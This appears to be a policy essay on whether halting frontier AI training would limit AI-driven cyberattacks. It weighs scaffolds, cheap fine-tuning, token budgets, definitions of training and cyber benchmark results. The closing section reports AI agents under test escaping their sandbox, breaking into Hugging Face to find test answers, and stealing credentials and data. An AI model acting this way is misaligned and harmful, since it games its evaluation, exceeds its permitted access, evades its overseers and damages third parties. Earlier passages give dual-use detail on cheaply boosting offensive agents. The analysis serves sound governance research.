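A training-only halt could increase the computation available for running models, because developers could use chips they no longer needed for frontier training. This is untested, since no industry-wide halt has happened, but the technical part is well supported. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that the graphics chips used for training also work for inference. Its example is Anthropic's agreement to use all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, to improve service for Claude subscribers. Fortune (2025) also cites a note in which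 analysts say that inference often doesn't need the latest hardware, and that using more chips can make up for older hardware.

A halt would probably increase the computation available for running models only modestly. Deloitte projected that inference would take about two-thirds of all AI computation in 2026, according to Saturn Cloud's *Inference Inflection*. If the remaining third were all training and every chip moved across, the computation available for running models would rise by half. The actual increase would be smaller, because a training-only halt would leave smaller training runs and much research untouched. Even a 50% increase is only a little more than half a doubling, whereas AISI's step from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million is more than four doublings.

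Cheaper computation would make little difference to most individual attackers, because a shortage of chips rarely stops someone from making a $168 attempt. It would matter more to those who run models at very large scale, such as a criminal group attacking thousands of companies or a software firm checking all its code for flaws.

Developers might not offer the chips to customers. The AI Futures Project's stopgap would require American companies to offer them, but under a looser halt, companies could use them for experiments or to train smaller models. Companies could also order fewer new chips, and the extra capacity would then shrink as the old ones wore out.

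## Better tools and light further training, and where a halt draws the line

People can also get more out of a finished model by improving the software around it or by training it a little further. Neither requires a new frontier model. Whether a halt would allow them depends on its definition of training.

### How tools and scaffolds help

A model often fails at a long task for reasons that have little to do with gaps in its knowledge. It may lose track of an earlier result, repeat an approach that has already failed, or finish without checking its work. A scaffold's memory and checks can prevent some of these failures, and its tools let the model test its work as it goes.

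Google Project Zero (2024), a team of security researchers at Google, reported that the Big Sleep agent, using Google's 2024 model Gemini 1.5 Pro, found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the same day, before it reached an official release. The team then searched for the same flaw with a conventional automated testing tool and had not found it after 150 hours of processor time. Even so, the team thought that a testing tool built for one particular program would probably do at least as well as Big Sleep. The team did not report how Gemini 1.5 Pro performed without the agent's tools, so this case does not show how much the scaffold contributed.

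A fairer measure keeps the model fixed and changes only the scaffold. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) did this with alias2-mini on 33 Cybench challenges. The best single scaffold solved 15, four scaffolds solved 17 between them, and a system in which different scaffolds shared their findings solved 19. The improvement from 15 to 19 is about a quarter, but it rests on only four challenges. Some of the gain may also come from making four attempts instead of one.

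Software engineering results cover stronger models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of AI agents, reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved 23.2% of tasks with one scaffold and 38.8% with another. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was only 73.2% to 77.6%, and part of that difference may come from comparing two versions of Opus. But Opus also had fewer failures to remove. The better scaffold removed about a fifth of GPT-4o's failures and up to a sixth of Opus's, so the benefits were much closer than the raw scores suggest. Replacing the model helped more. With nearly the same scaffold, moving from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4 removed almost half of the failures.

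Elaborate scaffolds may add little on such tasks. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, notes that a deliberately minimal scaffold reached about 74% on a standard software test, and hypothesises that added complexity brings diminishing returns. But an intrusion with dozens of steps gives a scaffold more to organise than a single software repair, and these comparisons don't test work of that length. Goemans and colleagues may therefore still be right that complex scaffolds gain more from better models.

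Testers of recent models treat the scaffold as a source of uncertainty. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam's offensive cyber ability as competent but clearly bounded. It adds that the score reflects the scaffold as much as the model, and that a stronger scaffold could raise it substantially.

A good scaffold would also stay useful for longer under a halt. *Cochise* (2026), which presents a scaffold for security testing, considers the possibility that later models will do for themselves what a scaffold now organises, but a halt would prevent those models from being trained. Attackers might not have to build a scaffold from scratch either. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) reports that an agent assembled from public components came first among student teams in a hacking contest.

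### What $36 bought

Wei and colleagues tested how far an attacker could improve an agent on a very small budget. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with an existing scaffold. They tried five changes:

- making more attempts at each task
- allowing more rounds of action and response within an attempt
- having the model revise its instructions after a failure
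- fine-tuning the model on its own successes
- having the model redesign the scaffold's workflow

The agent had no help from human experts or stronger models, and only the fine-tuning changed its weights.

The researchers tested extra attempts and extra rounds on three sets of capture-the-flag challenges: InterCode CTF, NYU CTF and Cybench. Their main comparison used 36 InterCode CTF tasks kept apart from the agent's practice tasks. The unmodified agent solved 58% of these tasks on a single attempt. With a budget of eight hours on one H100, an Nvidia chip for AI work, the best change raised this score to above 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. The computing time cost less than $36.

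Revising the instructions after each failure helped most, and did better than simply trying again. Part of the gain came from retrying, though, because the 58% baseline allowed only one attempt. An attacker with only one chance at a target would therefore not get the full gain.

The researchers fine-tuned the model on only 33 records of it solving practice tasks. After five passes through the records, the fine-tuned model did better than the original on new tasks. After ten passes, its first attempts at the practice tasks had improved further, but its attempts had become more alike, so retrying helped less. Fine-tuning and workflow redesign also used more of the budget, because an attacker has to gather practice tasks and test each new version.

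The model is old, and the tasks are easy because InterCode CTF comes from a competition for high-school students. We therefore can't use the 40% figure to estimate the gain for a current frontier model on a difficult target. A model that already solves nine tasks in ten can't improve by that much.

Newer research supports the idea that a little training can make a model more reliable. *CyberForge* (2026) trained small models on records of larger models doing security work. Before training, a model with 12 billion parameters edited a program and checked the result on 20.7% of tasks. After training, it did so on 82.7%. The study attributes the improvement entirely to the model reaching the checking stage. Like the 33 examples, this training seems to have made the model finish work more often that it could already finish some of the time.

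A larger effort may achieve much more. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) reports that a seven-person team trained open-weight models to what the paper calls leading cyber capability for AI agents. If small teams can do this, a halt that exempts all fine-tuning would leave a large gap.

### Gains expressed as training compute

Percentage gains on different tests are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose developers train a model with C operations and then improve it, for instance by adding a tool. If they would have needed C′ operations to reach the same score through training alone, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means the improvement raised the score on that test as much as training with five times the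 compute would have.

Davidson and colleagues applied this measure to published results. Most of the improvements they studied scored above 5, and some above 20. For example, Toolformer is a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times more training compute. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much compute as Toolformer's original training. Across the survey, fine-tuning typically took less than 1% as much compute as the original training.

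These gains look large compared with the growth in training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a fivefold gain equals about 14 months of growth, and a twentyfold gain about 26 months.

The comparison exaggerates what users could recover during a halt. More training usually improves a model across many tasks, while a calculator helps mainly with arithmetic. The survey did not cover cyber tasks, and it left open how much people could gain by combining techniques. Its figures are from 2023, and Goemans and colleagues observe that standard tools and prompts have since become ubiquitous. Today's models therefore already include some of these gains, and users cannot get them a second time.

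### What counts as training

The narrowest halt would stop only the pre-training of new frontier models. Developers could still run reinforcement learning on the base models they already had.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, defines a training run much more broadly in its 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft covers any computation that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It classes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training.

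The draft caps post-training at 10^23 operations and bans new models that need more than 10^24. For permitted runs above 10^22, developers would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no approval.

The two definitions give different answers in several hard cases.

| Case | Halt on frontier pre-training only | MIRI's draft agreement |
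|---|---|---|
| Large reinforcement-learning run on an existing model | Allowed | Banned above 10^23 operations |
| Customer fine-tuning | Allowed | No approval needed up to 10^22 operations |
| Training a small model on a large model's outputs | Allowed if the small model is below the frontier | Limits apply to the small model's training |
| Automatic scaffold improvement | Allowed | Outside the definition of training |
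| Newer checkpoint of a released model | Allowed if it comes from post-training | Depends on how much training follows the agreement |

The broad definition makes the most difference for large reinforcement-learning runs. MIRI's draft puts the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, at about 3 × 10^24 operations, and that of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model the same company built from it, at about 4 × 10^24. These estimates are rounded, but they suggest that turning V3 into R1 took several times the draft's post-training limit. Without such a limit, developers could keep doing runs of this kind throughout a halt.

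**Customer fine-tuning.** Most customer fine-tuning is much smaller. If a model took 10^25 operations to train, fine-tuning it with 1% as many would use 10^23, exactly the draft's limit. Fine-tuning with 0.1%, Toolformer's level, would use 10^22, the point where monitoring begins. Wei and colleagues' main comparison used at most about 3 × 10^19 operations in total, some 350 times below the monitoring threshold. A limit low enough to cover it would also cover a great deal of ordinary business use.

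A halt could instead draw the line at how much a change alters what a model can do. EU law already has a related idea, "substantial modification", and *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) connects it to 48 ways of adapting an existing model. A limit based on capability would catch small training runs with large effects, but somebody would have to test the modified models. Developers of closed models could test those fine-tuned on their own servers, but nobody could reliably test open-weight models modified on private machines.

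When a small model is trained on a large model's outputs, the draft counts the small model's training but not the computation the large model uses to produce the examples. Davidson and colleagues estimated that learning from a larger model's detailed explanations improved a model about as much as ten times more training compute would, for about 2.5% of the original training cost. This method mainly helps smaller models catch up, so it matters most if a halt aims to limit who has dangerous capability.

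*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that limits on training compute work only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters of chips and models below the limit remain safe. The second condition fails if a small model can learn enough from a dangerous one to become dangerous itself.

**Automatic scaffold improvement** can look a lot like training. In *SelfOp* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini attempts security tasks while the same model, in a separate role, rewrites a text file of guidance for later attempts. *SelfOp* calls this text the "learnable parameters", but the model's weights never change. MIRI's draft defines "parameters" as the values that govern how information passes through a neural network, and it expressly excludes prompting.

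The draft also restricts research, and its notes extend the restriction to algorithms used when a model runs. That might stop work on a general method for improving scaffolds. But the draft exempts research on specific applications that does not advance general abilities, and this might cover work on a scaffold built only for cyber tasks. MIRI wrote the draft to prevent superintelligence, which did not require blocking every way to improve cyberattacks.

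An automatically improved scaffold is not necessarily better than a hand-built one. *Harness Engineering* cites a system that improved its own scaffold automatically and reached 71.9% on the software test where the minimal hand-built scaffold scored about 74%. The two scaffolds may have used different models, so this is only weak evidence against automation.

**Newer checkpoints.** A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in training. AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. The earlier one finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, and the later one in six. The later one also finished "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts, which the earlier one never did in AISI's tests. AISI concluded that notable jumps in capability do not always require a new model release.

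The result on "The Last Ones" is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If the two checkpoints were equally good and nine of their 20 combined attempts succeeded, the later one would do at least this much better by chance about 18% of the time. The success on "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more likely.

AISI does not say how much training separated the checkpoints, and under MIRI's draft that amount would matter more than the model's name. Anthropic could still release the later checkpoint if it had finished the training before a halt began, but any further training would be subject to the post-training limit. A limit on each run would also need a rule for adding runs together, or a developer could split one long programme of updates into many runs that each stay under the limit.

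### Where other proposals draw the line

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. The strict limits on training range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Only MIRI's draft has a separate strict limit on post-training, so the other proposals need another way to deal with further training of existing models. They could, for example, count it towards a model's total, but a model well below the limit could then still be trained much further.

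Other plans avoid counting operations. The "hardwired" pause would rely on new chips that are impractical for training, so training any kind of model would become harder as the old chips wore out. The AI Futures Project's stopgap would require American companies to run models only for outside customers. This would rule out a large internal reinforcement-learning run without anyone having to decide whether the result was a new model, but fine-tuning that a customer ordered would need a separate rule.

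Existing law offers little help. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no regime with a compute threshold attaches any duty to the computation used to run a model. The regimes that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* examined also rely on developers' self-reported figures, and none has an independent technical way to check whether a developer has used fine-tuning or another model's outputs to stay below a threshold.

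A broad definition is also harder to enforce, because it covers smaller runs. MIRI's draft would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept in a monitored facility. At the speed the draft assumes, 16 H100s would take about 73 days to reach the post-training limit, and a hidden group of 100 would take less than 12. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres only above roughly 10,000 H100s, and MIRI expects groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The post-training limit would therefore constrain companies with declared data centres much more than a small group that had hidden its chips.

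### Gains that no definition of training reaches

A broad definition of training partly answers the claim that a halt would achieve little. A halt under that definition would stop the large reinforcement-learning runs that developers could otherwise use to keep improving their models, and it could stop major updates to models already on the market. Critics who count those gains against every halt are objecting to a narrow definition of training.

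They have a stronger case for changes that don't alter the weights. Larger token budgets, revised instructions, new tools and better scaffolds all remain available during a halt, even when a model designs the changes. Fine-tuning does alter the weights, but small runs fall below any practical limit on training.

In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the largest gain came without any training, and the fine-tuning was too small to be monitored under MIRI's draft. Covering either would require rules on how people use models. MIRI concedes in the draft that such rules would be necessary for any model already capable of causing catastrophe when used.

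## Whether the next frontier model still matters

Under any workable definition of training, a halt would still let people improve how they use existing models, so its value depends on how much of the lost progress they could make up that way. If a larger budget and a better scaffold can match what the next model could do, a halt mostly makes attacks more expensive; otherwise, it also prevents some attacks.

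### The binding constraint

Capability depends on several inputs at once, including the model, the computation that runs it, the scaffold and the skill of the people using it. The binding constraint is the input whose small increase would raise capability most. Because the inputs come in different units, the comparison has to use equal percentage increases. Let C be capability, M the compute used to train the model, and E the resources spent on elicitation. The model is the binding constraint when

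∂C/∂ln M > ∂C/∂ln E

which means that 1% more training compute would add more capability than 1% more elicitation.

How much the next frontier model matters depends on the user. An office that uses a frontier model only to summarise emails would gain little from a better one, but might gain a great deal by connecting its current model to its files. A laboratory that has already tried every tool and a budget of 100 million tokens would gain little from more of either, but might gain a great deal from a better model. The claim that models are no longer the bottleneck may therefore be true for most users but false for the most skilled attackers.

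The definition also leaves out price. Training a leading model with 1% more compute can cost millions of dollars, while adding 1% more computation to a $100 run costs a dollar. An attacker may therefore reasonably spend money on elicitation even when the model is the binding constraint, and during a halt there is no better model to buy. Containment then depends on how far elicitation can make up for the untrained model.

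### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes to the extent that more of one makes up for less of the other, as extra blankets make up for a weak heater. They are complements when more of one makes the other more useful, as a better road does for a fast car.

Suppose an old model gains 10 points on a test with each tenfold increase in tokens, and its successor scores 14 points more on the same starting budget. If the successor also gains 10 points per tenfold increase, the gap stays at 14 points, and the old model can always match the successor by using about 25 times as many tokens (10^1.4). If the successor gains 20 points per tenfold increase, the gap widens to 24 points once both budgets have grown tenfold, and the old model then needs about 250 times as many tokens as the successor. If the old model stops improving before it reaches the successor's score, no budget is large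 enough.

If training stops and elicitation is mainly a substitute for new models, capability keeps rising as long as somebody pays for elicitation, though each new ability costs more than it would have with a new model. If elicitation is mainly a complement to new models, capability rises while people learn to make full use of the models they have, and then its growth slows. In that case, the halt would also prevent the gains from applying better tools to better models.

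Comparing old and new models on the same budget, then checking whether extra spending closes the gap, would help show whether spending substitutes for newer models or complements them. A series of new attack records just after a halt would not settle this, because both views predict progress in the first months. In AISI's token-budget studies so far, recent models gained more than older ones from the same budget increases, which favours the second view.

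### What new models add at a fixed budget

AISI's time-horizon estimates suit this comparison because every model gets the same 2.5 million tokens per task and the same simple scaffold. In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends substantially.

AISI could not tell whether those two models began a faster trend or were an isolated jump, and both were close to the test's ceiling. The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months comes from a small number of models, but leaving out any one of them only moves it to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's separate results on software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

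Progress on the hardest narrow tasks was just as fast. AISI reports that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, and that about a year later Mythos Preview completed such tasks 73% of the time. A fixed token budget somewhat favours newer models, which use fewer tokens on the tasks they solve, so some older models might have solved more tasks with a larger budget.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. Most of them test exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

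Epoch AI also found that an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in capability, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April 2026 was much stronger. People who compared GPT-5.5 with the early checkpoint reasonably concluded that Mythos Preview was not unusually capable. A halt that covered only pre-training might not have prevented the improvement between the two versions.

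### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, shows the clearest contrast between an older model and its successors. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Engadget reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

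Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated infrastructure problem ended one other run early. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did not succeed in any attempt. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, at 95% confidence, but a model that usually fails would almost never produce such a result.

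The two Astra models differed mainly in price and speed. An attacker with the older model could get the same result as with the newer one by paying about two and a half times as much, but nobody has found a budget at which Sol gets that result.

Help Net Security reports that both Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. A scaffold can prompt a model to test its hypotheses, but it is harder to see how one could supply good hypotheses.

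The small network and the lack of a security team made success easier than it would be against a real company. So did several other features of the test:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Astra's refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round them.
- AISI had turned off one group of Windows security features because it did not work well on the simulated machines.
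- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

- The models had one narrow goal, which was to gain control of an administrator account.
- A setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though they still had no login credentials.

These caveats weaken conclusions about real companies more than they weaken the comparison between models, because Sol failed on the same range. The setup error is a partial exception. If the models had started outside the network, as AISI intended, the Astra models might have failed too, and the test would have shown no difference between them and Sol. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

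AISI calls the Astra results "a floor, not a ceiling" because a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human helper could improve them. The same changes could also have helped Sol where it failed. For example, a skilled team working with Sol might have got further than Sol did alone. AISI did not measure how much any of the models could help a human attacker.

### Where Astra improved on Sol, and where it didn't

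Irregular worked with OpenAI to compare the same two generations on a wider range of skills. Its FrontierCyber suite contains 226 challenges on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. CyScenarioBench tests long, multi-stage attacks. The remaining tests use 22 short exercises in three areas.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
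| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Short exercises: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Short exercises: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short exercises: evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Astra solved about two and a half times as many FrontierCyber challenges as Sol. Irregular also found that Astra's successful runs would have been substantially cheaper than Sol's at the same price per token. The difficulty labels deserve less weight than the totals because Irregular assigned them by predicted difficulty, which evidently did not match how hard the challenges were for Sol. It did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges.

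Sol may be a closer substitute for Astra than their CyScenarioBench scores imply. If Sol had a 27% chance on every scenario, three attempts would give it a 61% chance of at least one success, slightly more than Astra's average. Retrying would not help on scenarios that Sol can never solve. Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, but earlier OpenAI models had already solved eight of those nine. Much of Astra's advantage on this test may be reliability, and an attacker who can retry freely can partly make up for Sol's lower reliability with more attempts.

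Astra barely improved on Sol in two of the skills, network attack and evasion. Sol already scored 94% on network attack, which left little room for improvement. On evasion, both models failed about half the time, and Astra scored only one percentage point higher. The test covers only a few exercises, but it suggests that a better model is not necessarily stealthier. Hiding may depend more on knowing how a particular organisation monitors its network, and a model often gets no sign that it has set off an alarm.

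The step from Sol to Astra also mattered under OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI had assessed Sol at the High threshold, but Astra's results in early tests were strong enough that OpenAI could not rule out Critical. A halt that began between Sol and Astra would have prevented that step. It is unknown whether people could have brought Sol to the same level by elicitation, but Sol's results on Zero Energy and the Elite challenges give little sign that they could have.

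### Flaws that older models could already find

The case for older models is strongest in vulnerability discovery, which is finding flaws in software before anyone has turned them into attacks. Epoch AI was unsure how much Mythos Preview had added in this area.

The evidence initially suggested a large effect. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations recorded after Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Mythos Preview. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, estimated that frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

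But Anthropic's programme also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models. Organisations that spend far more on searching will find more flaws even if the model is no better. Epoch AI could not separate the effect of the model from the effect of the extra spending, and it knew of no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to distinguish between the best models.

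Other evidence suggests that earlier models could have found many of the same flaws. AISLE, a start-up, claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. This supports the claim, made by researchers to WIRED, that older models could do such work with a refined scaffold. But recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in millions of lines of code, and a model that recognises real flaws may also report many that don't exist.

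Mythos Preview had a more realistic test on curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's developers had reportedly already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools.

Epoch AI takes this as a sign that older models had already found whatever Mythos Preview would have found. That is a good argument that older models can substitute for newer ones, but only for one unusually well-checked program. Most software has been checked far less, and few of its owners have time to arrange such checks.

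Vulnerability discovery is well suited to replacing a stronger model with many copies of a weaker one, because each copy can read a different part of a program. Someone then has to check the flaws they report, and Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview helped most with this step. It raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious, partly because it could test whether a flaw was real by trying to build an exploit. If a weaker model can't do this, people have to do the checking, and their time costs much more than tokens.

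Epoch AI's June 2026 finding was about Mythos Preview, and Irregular's later results are evidence against extending it to newer models. Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that Sol had missed, including some in widely used software and mobile systems. The next generation of models may have improved flaw discovery more than Mythos Preview did.

### The exchange rate between training and inference

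*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates how much elicitation it would take to replace a better model. Ruiloba Portilla made the estimate during a fellowship at MIRI, but it does not represent the institute's view.

Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by the compute used to train them, then averaged the ten best scores in each group on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, at different levels of token use. To score 70%, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed many more tokens than models trained with about 10^25. Ruiloba Portilla concluded that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times (10^1.4) as much inference compute to reach the same score.

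If a successor used 10^n times as much training compute, the older model needs 10^(1.4n) times as much inference to match it. To match a successor with 100 times the training compute, the older model therefore needs about 630 times as much inference, which raises the cost of a $100 run to about $63,000.

However, the token counts behind the estimate imply a lower figure. Models with less training needed 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times (1.16 orders of magnitude) more than the 111,300 needed by models with more training. The table shows both figures.

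| Successor's training compute | Cost of matching a $100 run, at 25 times per step | Cost at 14 times per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | $2,500 | $1,400 |
| 100 times as much | $63,000 | $21,000 |
| 1,000 times as much | $1.6 million | $300,000 |

The uncertainty is even larger than the gap between the columns suggests. An earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson, cited by Ruiloba Portilla, was that one step takes 10 to 100 times as much inference. At that rate, a $100 run could cost anywhere from $10,000 to $1 million after two steps.

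The figures also assume that every token takes the same amount of computation, but smaller models need less per token. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b used about nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b, and it uses about 1.4 times as many parameters to process each token. At that ratio, a smaller model that used 25 times as many tokens as a larger one would use about 18 times as much computation. But successors usually benefit from better training methods as well as more compute, so matching a real successor may take more computation than the table suggests.

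A science quiz is a poor guide to cyberattacks, but AISI's results allow a rough check. When AISI raised the token budget twentyfold, the time horizons of recent models grew about six or seven times. At one doubling every 4.7 months, the same gain from new models would have taken about a year. A tenfold increase in training compute takes about 20 months if compute doubles every six months. Extra inference therefore seems to save somewhat less time in AISI's cyber tests than the science quiz would suggest. People can also get the AISI gain only once, and only if they still use small token budgets.

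### Where extra inference stops helping

The exchange rate applies only while using more tokens still raises the older model's score. Scores flattened as token use rose in every half-year of model releases that Ruiloba Portilla examined, and in most of them the run that used the most tokens did not score highest. Once scores flatten, a higher score requires more training, so the table's sums no longer apply and its third row is mostly theoretical.

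On a graph, the combinations of training and inference that produce the same score form a rough L. In the bend, a user can trade one for the other. Along the arms, adding one achieves almost nothing without more of the other. Elicitation and training can thus be substitutes over one range of budgets and complements outside it, which may explain why people who have studied different tasks disagree sharply.

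The range also depends on the task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, gpt-oss-120b gained about five times as much from each increase in tokens as gpt-oss-20b did. On tau2-bench, which tests how well a model uses tools to help customers, the smaller model gained more. Larger models tended to have the advantage on harder tests. However, Ruiloba Portilla compared only two models, each at a low and a high setting, and left out repeated attempts, which often help in cyber work.

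Long intrusions look more like SciCode than tau2-bench. On "The Last Ones", Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5.2 both stalled well short of the end. Both results suggest that more tokens alone would not have been enough, but neither rules out that a better scaffold would have helped.

### Who can make do with an older model

Many attackers have not yet used most of what existing models offer. They are limited by how well they can elicit those capabilities, so a halt would change little for them at first. Moving from a small budget to a large one could improve their results on tasks like AISI's about as much as a year of new models would, at a price most criminals could afford.

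Criminal groups that attack many organisations have to limit what they spend on each attempt. At $100 per target, trying 1,000 companies costs $100,000. Matching a successor model trained with 10 times the compute would raise the total to $2.5 million, and matching one trained with 100 times the compute would raise it to $63 million. A group that expects large ransoms might pay $2.5 million but is unlikely to pay $63 million.

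A state could easily spend $63,000 on one important target, but time might limit it before money does. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours. A run 25 times as long would take 16 days, and one 630 times as long would take more than a year. Running copies in parallel can shorten a search for flaws, but it helps less with an intrusion in which each step depends on the last. Every extra day inside a network also gives its defenders another chance to notice the intrusion.

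For attackers who rely on open-weight models, the next model matters more. AISI found that two recent open models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. AISI is more cautious, warning that the present gap does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Someone would still have to train those models, and a halt that also bound open-weight developers could prevent that.

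Falling prices could make older models a better bargain. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard set of tests has fallen about 73-fold per year, or 27-fold by a more cautious calculation. At those rates, a 25-fold premium would disappear in nine months to a year. But much of the fall comes from newer, more efficient models, so prices would keep falling that fast only if a halt still allowed training below the frontier.

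For finding software flaws, elicitation can probably replace one tenfold increase in training compute for well-funded criminals and perhaps two for a state. At the recent rate of growth, that equals about 20 months of compute growth for the criminals and 40 for the state, but fewer months of overall progress, because training methods improve too. For long intrusions into hardened networks, the evidence does not support the claim that elicitation can replace even one generation, since Sol never managed what both Astra models did in every run they finished.

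## Risks that arise during training, and OpenAI's pause of August 2026

Some cyber harm happens before a model is released, while the arguments on both sides so far concern what people can do with it afterward. Developers train and test models by letting them act on computers, sometimes with the safeguards switched off, and a capable model can break into other people's systems without being asked to. OpenAI treats this as a route to severe harm separate from criminal misuse, and notes that it exists during development as well as after release.

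Restrictions on customers can't prevent this harm, because the model that causes it may have no customers. Even if the critics' four premises are all true, a training-only halt can still prevent at least some attacks that no control on deployed models could.

### The Hugging Face incident

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own.

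OpenAI had been testing how well two models could attack software. It ran them without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products, because it wanted to measure their full ability. The agents got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's later technical report, most of this activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release. That model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the test, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

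They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets on Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator access to clusters of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took passwords, keys and some private data, and used accounts on four other services without permission. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models and datasets, and OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. The Decoder cites Hugging Face's count of roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days.

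The agents reached the internet on July 8, and OpenAI did not connect them with the break-in until July 20. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach.

### How much of this a halt would have prevented

The July break-in happened during testing, so a halt that covered only training might not have prevented it. A developer can keep testing a finished model for years. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* reports that three Claude models, including Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, also reached the internet from a test environment and hacked outside organisations. Anthropic had already released Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. Meta had a similar incident with a model it was still developing, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new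 model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

But OpenAI had seen warning signs during training as well. On May 8, an agent in a training run received a task it could not complete without the internet, and it tried and failed to break through the restrictions. By May 26, other agents in OpenAI's research systems had reached the internet against the rules, and some had used other people's accounts to create files on Hugging Face. Agents in separate runs had also begun leaving one another messages. OpenAI trained the research model during this period, so some of the behaviour that caused the damage in July may have been learnt in training. A halt that began before May could have prevented that training.

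A model can do damage during reinforcement learning, when it uses real tools, but it takes no actions during pre-training. A halt on new pre-training alone would therefore leave most of this risk in place. The research model was no bigger than a model OpenAI already had, so OpenAI may have made it by training an existing base model further, which such a halt would have allowed.

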